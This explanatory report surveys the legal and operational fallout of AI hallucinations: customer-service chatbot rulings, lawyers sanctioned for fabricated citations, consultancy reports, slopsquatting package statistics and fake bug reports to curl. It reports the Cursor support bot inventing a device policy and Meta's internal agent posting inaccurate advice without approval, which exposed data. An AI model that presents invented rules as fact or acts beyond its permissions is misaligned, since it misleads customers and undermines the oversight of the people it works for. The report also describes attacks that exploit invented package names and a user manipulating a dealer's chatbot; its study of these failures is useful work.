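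The court held the provider to a strict standard for illegal content. For accuracy, it asked only whether the company had warned users clearly and used the technical safeguards that are common in the industry. The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and it used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up documents before it answers. The court found this sufficient. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University whose comments accompany the report by Song and Wu, describes the first standard as a duty to achieve a result and the second as a duty to make a reasonable effort, so a provider is at fault as soon as its model generates illegal content, but a false answer alone does not prove fault.

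Liang also failed to prove harm. He said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the facts and bringing the case, but he offered no evidence of a loss. The court added that the false information had not materially influenced his decision about where to apply. Neither side appealed.

The Hangzhou court had not published the judgment itself by February 2026, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. The details of the court's reasoning therefore come from its notice and from press and law-firm summaries.

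The two cases conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Air Canada was a deployer whose chatbot misstated the airline's own rules to Moffatt, who bought two tickets from the airline because of the answer. The Chinese company was a provider whose app answered questions on any subject. The app gave Liang false information about another institution's campus, but Liang disbelieved it and looked up the truth.

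A Chinese court could also distinguish a support agent from Liang's chatbot. The second of the court's four reasons was that the company had not used the model to communicate its own terms, but a shop does so when it sets up an agent to explain its refund policy. A judge of the Hangzhou court advised the public to treat generative AI as an aid for looking things up, not as an authority. That advice is sensible for a general chatbot but harder to apply to a shop's assistant, because the shop is the authority on its own refunds. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG, who is not the plaintiff, expects Chinese courts to demand more care from companies that have more control over a system and profit more from it.

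The result could also be different if a hallucination injured someone. The CTILS analysis treats what the court would have required in that case as an open question, but the court noted that providers must meet higher standards when their systems give medical or psychological help.

### The login rule that Cursor never had

A company can lose money because of an invented policy even if nobody sues. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant from the company Anysphere, found that the software logged them out when they switched between devices. One of them wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam". The email described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature, according to eWeek. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) explains that Sam was an AI bot and no such rule existed.

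The user posted the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, and other customers said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Many programmers work on several machines, so the supposed rule would have made the product much less useful to them. Michael Truell, one of Anysphere's founders, wrote on Reddit that the reply was incorrect and that the company was looking into a possible bug. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the cause seems to have been a timing error on slow connections, which created unwanted sessions. Truell apologised and said that the company had refunded the user and would label AI-written support emails.

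The bot apparently had no information about the bug and made up a plausible reason for the logouts. Replying "We don't know yet" would have been accurate and probably would not have harmed the company.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* lists the cancellations as reported. No one has published a count of them, and Anysphere did not answer Goldman's questions, so the size of the loss is unknown. It is also hard to see what most of these customers could have sued for. Someone who cancelled because of the invented rule had relied on a false statement, but mainly lost access to a product they could buy again. A customer who bought a second subscription for a second computer would have had a better claim, because the false rule would have directly caused that expense.

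### When could an invented promise bind the company?

Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which allows compensation for trusting a false statement even if it was never part of a contract. That meant Moffatt did not have to show that Air Canada had agreed to anything. A customer might instead argue that the agent made an offer, that she accepted it, and that the company must now honor it.

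The company gains little by arguing that no employee approved the offer. Courts generally judge an agreement by what each side's words and conduct would have meant to a reasonable person, not by what anyone privately intended. Nearly all American states have also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can form a contract with a customer even if no person has reviewed the terms. The company could argue more persuasively that the agent had no authority to make such an offer, or that the customer must have realised it was a mistake.

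In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another. A sales assistant who exceeds her instructions can still bind the shop to a deal if the shop's own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe she had the power to make it. This doctrine, called apparent authority, does not fit software neatly because it assumes that the agent is a legal person. The Hangzhou court refused to treat an app as an agent for this reason. Rivers avoided the problem by treating the chatbot's words as the airline's own.

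A court that took Rivers' approach would still have to decide what a reasonable customer would have understood, and much the same facts would matter. If a shop has an assistant quote prices on its sales page, a customer can reasonably take those prices to be the shop's. A secret instruction that limits discounts to 5% should not change this, because she cannot see it. But she could hardly believe that the assistant had the power to promise her €10,000 for a wrong answer about the weather, and the RMB 100,000 promise to Liang was of this kind.

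**Obvious mistake.** A customer generally cannot hold a company to an offer she knows is a mistake, and in some legal systems it is enough that she should have known. In *Chwee Kin Keong v. Digilandmall.com*, a well-known Singapore case from before AI agents, a website listed laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and six buyers ordered more than 1,600 of them. The Court of Appeal held in 2005 that the contracts were void because the buyers had known the price was wrong.

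In that case a person had entered the wrong price. When an agent invents a price, nobody at the company has typed or believed anything false, so it is less clear whose mistake counts. The same court faced a related problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The majority considered what the programmer of the profiting software knew when he wrote it, and allowed the trades to stand. That approach works for programs that always respond to the same input in the same way, but it is much harder to apply to a language model, whose developers do not choose its individual replies. If the customer is a person, though, a court can ask what she knew.

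### A discount, a car for a dollar, and a BMW

Suppose the shop's assistant invents a 10% discount on the €200 coat, and the customer orders the coat because of it. Shops often give such discounts, and this shop uses the assistant to quote prices, so she has no reason to suspect an error and has a good argument that the shop agreed to sell for €180. Her position is weaker if the checkout page then shows €200 and she pays without objecting, because the shop can argue she accepted the higher price. It is weaker still if the assistant offers the discount after she has paid. In common-law countries, such as England, Canada and the United States, a promise usually binds only if the other side gives something in return, and she would be giving nothing new.

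Suppose a car dealer's assistant invents a price of one dollar for a new car. The offer would almost certainly not bind the dealer, even if the assistant called it final, because the customer could not reasonably think that the dealer meant to sell a new car for a dollar. HotHardware's *Airline Ordered To Pay Passenger Attending Funeral After Chatbot Lies About Fare* mentions a similar real incident, in which a chatbot was "selling Chevy Tahoes for $1". In that incident, from December 2023, the user had first instructed the chatbot to agree with anything a customer said. This makes the buyer's case even weaker, since he caused the supposed mistake himself.

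A dispute in Toronto in 2026 falls between these two examples. Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell his 2021 BMW X3 back to the dealership that had sold it to him, and "Quinn" offered him C$27,162.79 by text message. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that Giacomelli asked for slightly more, and that Quinn arranged a meeting for that afternoon to "lock it in". An employee then phoned to say that Quinn was a chatbot and the offer was not valid. The dealership would pay at most C$20,000.

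The figure was exactly what Giacomelli still owed on his car loan. The sales manager said that the chatbot had mistaken the debt for the dealership's price after an employee's miscommunication. In Qiu and colleagues' terms, this looks more like a misreading of real information than a made-up number, though the effect on the seller was the same.

It is unclear whether the two sides had a contract. Giacomelli had not accepted the offer, and a counteroffer normally ends the offer it answers. But a lawyer consulted by CBC News thought Giacomelli could reasonably believe they had a deal, because the chatbot had set up the meeting. The price was about 36% above the dealership's real limit, which is high but not absurd for a used car. An expert might have noticed that it matched the loan to the cent, but a seller hoping to clear his debt could easily see that as good news. According to Carscoops'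 *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026), the chatbot never identified itself as AI, so Giacomelli had every reason to believe that Quinn had a salesperson's authority.

The dealership reinstated the offer after CBC News contacted it, so no court had to decide the dispute. It now lets only employees make buy-back offers. Companies have good reason to settle disputes of this size, since paying a few thousand dollars can cost less than a lawsuit and the publicity around it. This may be one reason there are so few rulings.

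### Keeping the promise or paying for the reliance

If an invented promise binds the company as a contract, the customer should end up where she would be if the promise had been true. If she can claim only for misrepresentation, she should end up where she would be if the agent had never made the false statement. The amounts can differ widely:

| What the agent invents | If the company must keep the promise | If it must only compensate reliance |
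|---|---|---|
| A 60-day refund window, told to a customer on day 25 of a real 30-day window | €200 for the returned coat | The same, because she would otherwise have returned it in time |
| The same window, told to her on day 40 | €200 for the returned coat | Nothing, because her right to a refund had already ended |
| A 10% discount on a €200 coat | €20 | Nothing, if she would have bought it at full price |
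| A price of €1 for a €30,000 car | €29,999 | At most the cost of going to collect it |

The middle column applies only if the promise is binding. That is very unlikely for the car and doubtful for the refund on day 40, because the customer has already bought the coat and again offers nothing new in return. Even a claim for compensation for the trip to the car dealer would probably fail, because it is not reasonable to rely on such a price.

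The first two rows involve the same false sentence. To know what its agent's errors could cost, a shop would therefore need to record both what the agent told each customer and when the customer asked.

Moffatt's case resembles the first row. If the chatbot had given the correct rule, Moffatt could presumably have applied for the reduced fare before flying and paid about what the chatbot's version promised. Compensating Moffatt for relying on the chatbot therefore came to roughly the same sum as honouring the promise. Rivers could also use the bereavement fare as the market value of the flights, because Air Canada really offered that fare and the chatbot was wrong only about when to claim it. A customer whose agent invents a discount has no such fare to cite. If the €200 coat is worth €200, she has lost nothing by Rivers' method, and would have to persuade a court that the shop had agreed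 to sell it for €180.

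## What happens when invented material enters professional work?

Moffatt won partly because a customer could reasonably trust the information on an airline's website. A lawyer who copies an invented case into a court filing can't make the same argument, because checking the case was her job, and by signing the filing she told the judge she had done it. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her position.

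Courts have held lawyers responsible for what they file, regardless of who or what wrote it. In December 2025, a California appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $7,500 over fabricated quotes without deciding whether he had used AI. The judges reasoned that "the signatory attorney is responsible for the content of the brief", according to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025). In *Smith v. Farwell*, a 2024 Massachusetts case, the lawyer did not know that an AI system had helped prepare his filings. The judge reduced the penalty for that reason but still imposed one, writing that "No inquiry is not a reasonable inquiry" (Bridgetower Media Newswires, 2024).

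The rule makes the person who can check most easily responsible for checking. If judges had to assume that any cited case might be fictional, they would have to redo every lawyer's research. The rule also gives the court someone to punish, since a language model has no licence to revoke.

### Mata v. Avianca

In the best-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research the response because his firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal cases. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the response, and they filed it on 1 March 2023. It cited at least six decisions that did not exist and included invented quotes from one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

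Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find the cases. Mata's lawyers did not withdraw them. When the court asked for copies, Mata's lawyers filed on 25 April what looked like the text of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, they began to tell the truth only on 25 May, after Judge P. Kevin Castel had ordered one of them to explain why he should not be punished.

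In June, Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to write to Mata and to each real judge whose name appeared on a fake decision. In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Castel compared AI tools to the help that lawyers get from junior colleagues and databases, and saw "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool". But he found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith because they had avoided learning the truth and had misled the court. If they had admitted the problem in March, he wrote, the record would have looked quite different.

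Rule 11 limits a sanction (a court's penalty for misconduct in a case) to what is enough to deter others from doing the same. The $5,000 sanction and worldwide publicity do not seem to have been enough to do that.

### What the database counts

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings to find out whether they were a real problem. He had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

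Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts court decisions. It includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated fabrications, usually fake citations, and discussed the matter in more than a passing remark. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It excludes accusations that the court ignored and fabrications that nobody noticed. Many entries record a warning rather than a penalty.

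Most of the people involved are not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026, when it held 2,184 cases. Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, puts the worldwide number of cases involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

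Vaquill's breakdown of the 587 American lawyer cases shows that the usual outcome is mild. Only 116 are flagged for a professional sanction, and 158 list a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. These sums include both fines and payments towards the other side's legal fees. Only 117 entries name the tool involved. About half of those name ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product made for lawyers.

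The lawyer cases numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. The count probably jumped in 2025 partly because Charlotin started looking that year. His total for all kinds of litigant has since begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, a pace that would give about 200 by the end of December. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

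That may be right, but the latest figures are likely to grow. The database gained 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but held only 117 for the whole quarter so far, so at least 33 of the additions were probably older decisions. Decisions also come some time after the filings they concern, so a fall in decisions is weak evidence of what lawyers filed last month.

None of these numbers is an error rate. To calculate one, Charlotin would need to know how many filings people prepared with AI and how many of those contained fabrications, including the ones no one caught, but neither number exists. If lawyers used AI for twice as many filings and each filing was half as likely to contain a fake, the count would stay the same even though the tools had improved. Charlotin says he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". The database can't show whether he is right,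 but it does prove that fabrications continued after the publicity around *Mata*.

Scientific papers allow a better measurement because a researcher can check every reference, not just those that led to a dispute. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 citations to works that do not exist. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. If courts are similar, many fake citations in court filings have also gone unnoticed.

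### Sanctions in 2026

American courts have responded very differently to similar conduct. In a Massachusetts insurance coverage dispute, a federal judge found that a California attorney had relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings in three filings. The judge barred him from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the opposing lawyers' costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. His clients, who presumably did not write the filings, had to continue without him.

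In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June, the federal appeals court for the western states fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also required their firm to certify its filings for two years. The appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi imposed the same sum but no suspension in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February. The largest American figure, according to Vaquill, is $110,204.38 in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the court issued orders in December 2025 and March 2026.

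Other courts imposed harsher penalties or none. *A Pox On Everyone's House* (Embry, 2026) reported in June that a Mississippi court had disqualified all four attorneys in one case. The federal appeals court in Chicago only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence" after he filed what a dissenting judge called an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations. The dissenter wanted a sanction like those the same court had imposed in other recent cases, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. The median is therefore a poor guide to the penalty a lawyer will face for a fake citation.

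Prosecutors have made the same mistake, with more at stake than money. In August, *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026) reported that a California appeals court had appointed a judge to investigate how AI errors got into four criminal cases in the county. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a case that did not exist, and two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian, quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. If so, she may not have meant to use AI.

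### A lawyer who thought the tool had checked

One lawyer for the insurer State Farm believed she had taken the seemingly obvious precaution of buying software made for legal work instead of using a general chatbot.

A homeowner in Carson, California, sued State Farm and others over the rebuilding of her house after a fire. Her lawyers found that State Farm's motions relied on nonexistent cases, invented quotes and rulings that no court had made, and raised this at a court conference on 7 August 2026. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* describes the explanations that State Farm's outside lawyers then filed. Jacquelene Robinson, who had drafted the motions, confirmed that seven cited cases, spread over eight filings, did not exist. She had used an AI tool called Irys. She wrote that she had mistakenly thought it was part of her firm's subscription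 to Westlaw, a long-established legal database, and that it "performed an internal cite check".

Her mistake is easier to understand than Schwartz's. *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Irys offers a citation checker, but that its current documentation describes the checker as a separate function and that its case-law search runs on the free database CourtListener. Brinsa notes that this doesn't establish which version or features Robinson had. It does show how a user could see that a product has a checker and assume it had already run.

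The lead lawyer, Kenneth Katel, said he had not known she was using AI but accepted full responsibility. A Los Angeles judge later ordered an attorney for State Farm to pay $999.99, one cent below the threshold at which California law requires notice to the State Bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. The judge evidently wanted to punish the error without putting the lawyer's licence at risk.

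A real connection to Westlaw would not have removed the duty to check. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product from Westlaw's owner, and the appeals court held that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools that look up documents before answering still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. The study tested 2024 versions of the tools, so current ones may do better. Looking up the citations would catch the seven invented cases, but someone still has to read a real case to know whether it supports the lawyer's argument.

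The firm's own supervision can fail in the same way. In 2025, the law firms K&L Gates and Ellis George filed a brief with AI-generated research in a different lawsuit against State Farm. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations, Dupré reported in *If You Can't Pay the Fine, Don't Do the Crime*. Michael Wilner, the retired judge overseeing the dispute, fined the firms about $31,000 but spared the individual lawyers. He called the episode "a collective debacle", according to the ABA Journal. When several people work on a document, each can assume that someone else has checked it.

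### The Deloitte report

Consultants' duty to check their work comes mainly from their contracts and the general law of negligence. They do not sign their reports under Rule 11, and no judge reads them. *Cybersecurity Law & Strategy*'s *When AI Gets It Wrong* (2026) argues that consultants and financial advisers who rely on unverified AI output will fall below professional standards, just as lawyers do. Courts have rarely tested this argument, because clients and consultants tend to settle such problems between themselves.

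The leading example comes from Australia, where the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report by Deloitte in July 2025. The report, which cost about A$440,000, was about the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss obligations such as job-search appointments. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a law professor at his university with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He then found about 20 errors, including references to academic work that did not exist and an invented quote from a federal court judgment, and alerted the press.

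That October, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte had confirmed some footnotes and references were wrong and had agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department published a corrected version. Unlike the original, it disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, through Microsoft's Azure service.

The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. This is only partly reassuring. If a consultant can delete sources without changing any conclusion, the conclusions either rested on other evidence or did not depend on the cited research, and a client paying for a review of the evidence would want to know which. The invented quote was also more serious than a wrong footnote, because the report dealt with whether the system followed the law and the quote misled the government about what a court had decided.

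Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem within weeks. In November 2025, The Independent, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, found at least four false citations in a health workforce plan for which the provincial government had paid almost C$1.6 million. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, that it would correct them, and that it stood by its recommendations.

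The problem continued among large consultancies after the publicity in Australia and Canada. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* that a KPMG publication about AI contained fabrications. A firm that gives away such a report has no fee to refund, so the damage is mostly to its reputation.

In medicine, the most relevant evidence comes from product tests, not disciplinary cases. Auditors in Ontario found that AI note-taking tools intended for doctors had produced incorrect, incomplete or hallucinated information during the province's procurement process, according to CBC's *Medical AI Transcriber "Hallucinated," Generating Errors* (2026). A false entry in a patient's notes could do more harm than a fake footnote, because the next doctor may rely on it when prescribing. It is also harder to spot, because often only the patient and the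 doctor know what they said to each other, whereas anyone can look up a court case.

### Who found the errors

In both *Mata* and the State Farm case, the other side's lawyers found the fakes. They had a reason to check the invented cases, which supported arguments against their client, and a database to check them in. In *Mata* this took two weeks. Judges increasingly expect opposing lawyers to catch fakes. In the past year, courts have criticised lawyers for missing fake citations in the other side's filings, and in at least two cases refused them legal fees or other relief, according to an ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026). Lawyers who find fakes may be paid for the work. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, after imposing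 sanctions that ended the case.

Judges sometimes find the errors themselves. Wilner found those in the K&L Gates case when the brief interested him enough that he looked up the decisions it cited.

Deloitte's reports had no opposing party to check them. The Australian department accepted and published one with invented sources, and the errors became public within about two months because a reader happened to know the supposed author's work. The Canadian report had been public for about six months before journalists exposed its false citations. These intervals cover only errors that somebody caught. A confidential report to a company's board may never reach an outside reader, so its invented sources could easily go undetected permanently.

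### Penalties for the error and for hiding it

Courts punish lawyers for filing invented material, and usually punish them more severely if they conceal it. In *People v. Crabill*, a 2023 Colorado disciplinary case, a lawyer discovered fake citations in his filing before a hearing, did not tell the judge, and falsely blamed an intern. He told the truth only later, and the disciplinary judge suspended him for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. In *Fletcher*, the court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. The judges in *Lnu* made a similar remark about the lawyers' failure to disclose their use of AI when they corrected their filing.

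An incomplete correction can count as concealment. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported, and the court called this a cover-up. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who removed the quotation marks from invented quotes but left his inaccurate account of the cases unchanged. The court in that case ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

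These cases don't show exactly how much honesty reduces a penalty. Judges also consider how many fakes there were and how much work they caused, and the Oregon figure includes legal fees. The State Farm lawyers admitted their error within weeks and the penalty was under $1,000, but another judge might have set a higher one on the same facts. Deloitte's refund was not a punishment for concealment, although the firm disclosed its use of AI only after Rudge had found the errors.

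Invented material can have consequences long after a lawyer admits the error. In February 2025, a federal judge sanctioned a lawyer for letting colleagues file motions under his signature that he had not read and that contained hallucinated cases. More than a year later, he asked to appear in a Massachusetts lawsuit against Harvard, for which he needed the court's permission because he was not a member of the state's bar. The judge in *Glenn Wilder and others v. President Fellows of Harvard College and others* (2026) refused, citing the unread motions as ample grounds.

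## How does a fabrication become a security or operational failure?

When an agent makes something up about a computer system, an engineer may act on it within minutes, and a program may act on it before anyone has read it. A fake citation in a court filing usually takes days or weeks to cause trouble. The harm from a fabrication about a computer system can also spread further, because a wrong change to a shared system affects everyone who uses it.

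### Bad advice on Meta's internal forum

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked one of Meta's own AI agents to analyse it. The agent posted its answer in the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report. An employee followed the advice, and for almost two hours Meta staff could then open company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta rated the incident "SEV1", its second-highest severity level, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).

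Reporters could establish only that the agent's advice was inaccurate. The published accounts do not include the question, the advice or the change the employee made, so it is unclear whether the agent confabulated. It may have invented a command or a setting, or it may have repeated an outdated page from Meta's own documentation.

The agent gave false advice and posted it without approval. If the advice had been correct, the unapproved post would have broken a rule but probably done no damage. If the agent had shown the false advice only to the engineer, at least one person would have read it before it could reach the forum, though that might not have helped much, since the engineer could have believed it too. The Verge notes that it's unclear whether the engineer had planned to post the answer anyway.

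Some reports add a third failure that does not seem to have happened. SentiSense's *Meta Experiences Large Sensitive Data Leak Due to AI Agent Error* says the agent itself "bypassed identity and access management". The OECD incident monitor's AI-generated entry, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, refers to "autonomous harmful actions". But Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent only answered a question. The Information also describes the unapproved action as a forum post, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* attributes the next step, the change that exposed the data, to a second employee.

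Clayton also said that "no user data was mishandled", meaning that nobody misused the data, though someone may still have seen it. The Decoder reports no evidence that anyone exploited the access or made the data public. Both assurances appear to come from Meta, which has an interest in giving them.

Clayton partly blamed the engineer who acted on the advice, saying that other checks would have prevented the incident. The post had a footer identifying it as automated, and a reply in the thread showed that the employee knew this. The employee relied on the answer anyway, which is understandable on a forum where colleagues normally answer each other's questions. A colleague would often have tested a fix before recommending it, or admitted to being unsure.

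### Package names that attackers can claim

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries by typing a command with the package's name. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload.

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Usually the install command fails and the programmer loses a minute. But if an attacker has registered the invented name, the command succeeds and installs the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The word combines "slop", meaning careless AI output, with "typosquatting",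 the older trick of registering misspelled package names.

Unlike an invented refund policy, which stays false even if customers believe it, an invented software package can become real if an attacker publishes one under that name. A programmer who then looks it up will find that it exists, so a model's harmless mistake can become dangerous later without any change to the model.

In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open-source models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The models invented 205,474 different names, and 81% of these were each produced by only one model.

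*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the experiment on five newer models in April 2026, using the same set of about 40,000 programming questions. Roughly half came from the website Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest.

| Model | Share of named packages that were invented | Share of responses with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
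| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst figure in one column and the best in the other, mainly because 31.5% of its responses contained no usable code. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group, did about as well as the commercial ones, so the large 2024 gap between open and commercial models has closed among the leading ones. The best rate has hardly changed since GPT-4 Turbo.

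These rates may be lower or higher than a working agent's. Spracklen and colleagues released their prompts in January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower the rates. But the models also had no tools, and an agent that can search the registry before it writes the command should invent fewer names. If the agent also runs the command, though, a programmer loses the chance to see it first, when they might have noticed an odd name.

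Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported higher rates, from 4.6% to 6.1%. He lowered them in November after checking every name against the live registries. The largest correction concerned packages that are installed under one name and imported under another. For example, a Python programmer installs "opencv-python" but writes "import cv2" in the code. The earlier method could count that import as a fabrication even though the code was correct.

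All five models in the study invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of every model. The registries already block some of these names. PyPI's security team and the security company Socket reviewed an earlier, longer version of the list and found that outsiders could still register 41 of the Python names and 12 of the JavaScript ones.

There is much less evidence of actual attacks. Of the 2,282 names the models invented, 25 were real packages about six months later. One had contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22, so the number of malicious packages could be anything from 1 to 23. Some of the 25 may belong to researchers keeping the names from attackers, or to programmers who chose a plausible name by coincidence. Churilov did not look for victims, so the study does not show that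 anyone installed malware because a model recommended it.

The models also suggested at least 23 package names previously used for malware. They may have learned these names while the packages were still online, in which case the suggestions were outdated rather than invented.

Churilov's list of shared names became public by mistake in April and stayed online for six months, which provided some evidence on whether attackers are looking for such names. They do not seem to have used the list. One of its 104 names was registered in that time, compared with 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in both groups. But with so few names, the comparison could reliably have detected only a rise to about 10% or more.

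A programmer who checks only that a package exists can still install the wrong one. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small coding models that run on a programmer's own computer and found that half of the wrong names they produced already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes of popular ones. The prompts included deliberate attempts to elicit wrong names, so such names are probably less common in everyday work. When one does appear, programmers still need to check who published the package and whether it is the one they meant.

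### Invented flaws reported to curl

Fabrications can also do harm even if no one believes them in the end. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that billions of people use indirectly, used to pay rewards, called bug bounties, for reports of security flaws. During 2025 they received a growing number of worthless reports written with AI chatbots. Daniel Stenberg, the project's leader, describes them in his talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. Some reports described nonexistent vulnerabilities and cited functions that were not in the code. Others warned about strcpy, a common function that programmers can misuse but that is often harmless.

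A chatbot can write a false vulnerability report in a minute, but maintainers must read the code to prove that the flaw does not exist. At curl, one report took three or four members of the seven-person security team half an hour to three hours each, so a single fabrication could use up to 12 hours of work. The maintainers could not safely skim the reports, because the next one might be real.

The reward encouraged people to guess. A reporter could earn money from a correct report and would lose almost nothing from a false one, much as a model loses nothing for a wrong answer in the usual tests. Stenberg tried several remedies, according to LWN's report on his talk at the FOSDEM conference in early 2026. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming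 helped a little, but the project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

By April the invented reports had almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that 15% to 16% of the reports now described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood began. Nearly all of them still involved AI. Ending the bounty probably drove away some people who had been guessing for money, but better models must also have helped, since other open-source projects noticed the same improvement.

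The maintainers nevertheless had more work. In May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. If the share of correct reports was about the same in both years, the number that turned out not to be vulnerabilities also grew four- or fivefold. Many of these described ordinary bugs worth fixing, so they were not fabrications, but someone had to check each one.

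In July the curl project accepted no vulnerability reports, and Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly its best decision in a long while. By late October, he wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, it was receiving about ten new reports a day. He then announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the team would handle all but the serious flaws in public so that outsiders could help assess them. He expected the high volume of reports to last for months.

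Ignoring AI-written reports would have been a mistake, because AI tools were also finding real flaws. Engineers at the security company Aisle used them to examine curl's code for about a year, which led the project to publish 35 vulnerabilities. No other group or person has found as many, according to Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026). He credits the "team of skilled humans" behind the findings. Unlike the people who sent in invented flaws, Aisle's staff checked their tools' output themselves instead of leaving that work to the maintainers.

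In May, Stenberg reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its skill at finding flaws, had found only one vulnerability in curl. According to readers' comments under *High-Quality Chaos*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 defects using the same model.

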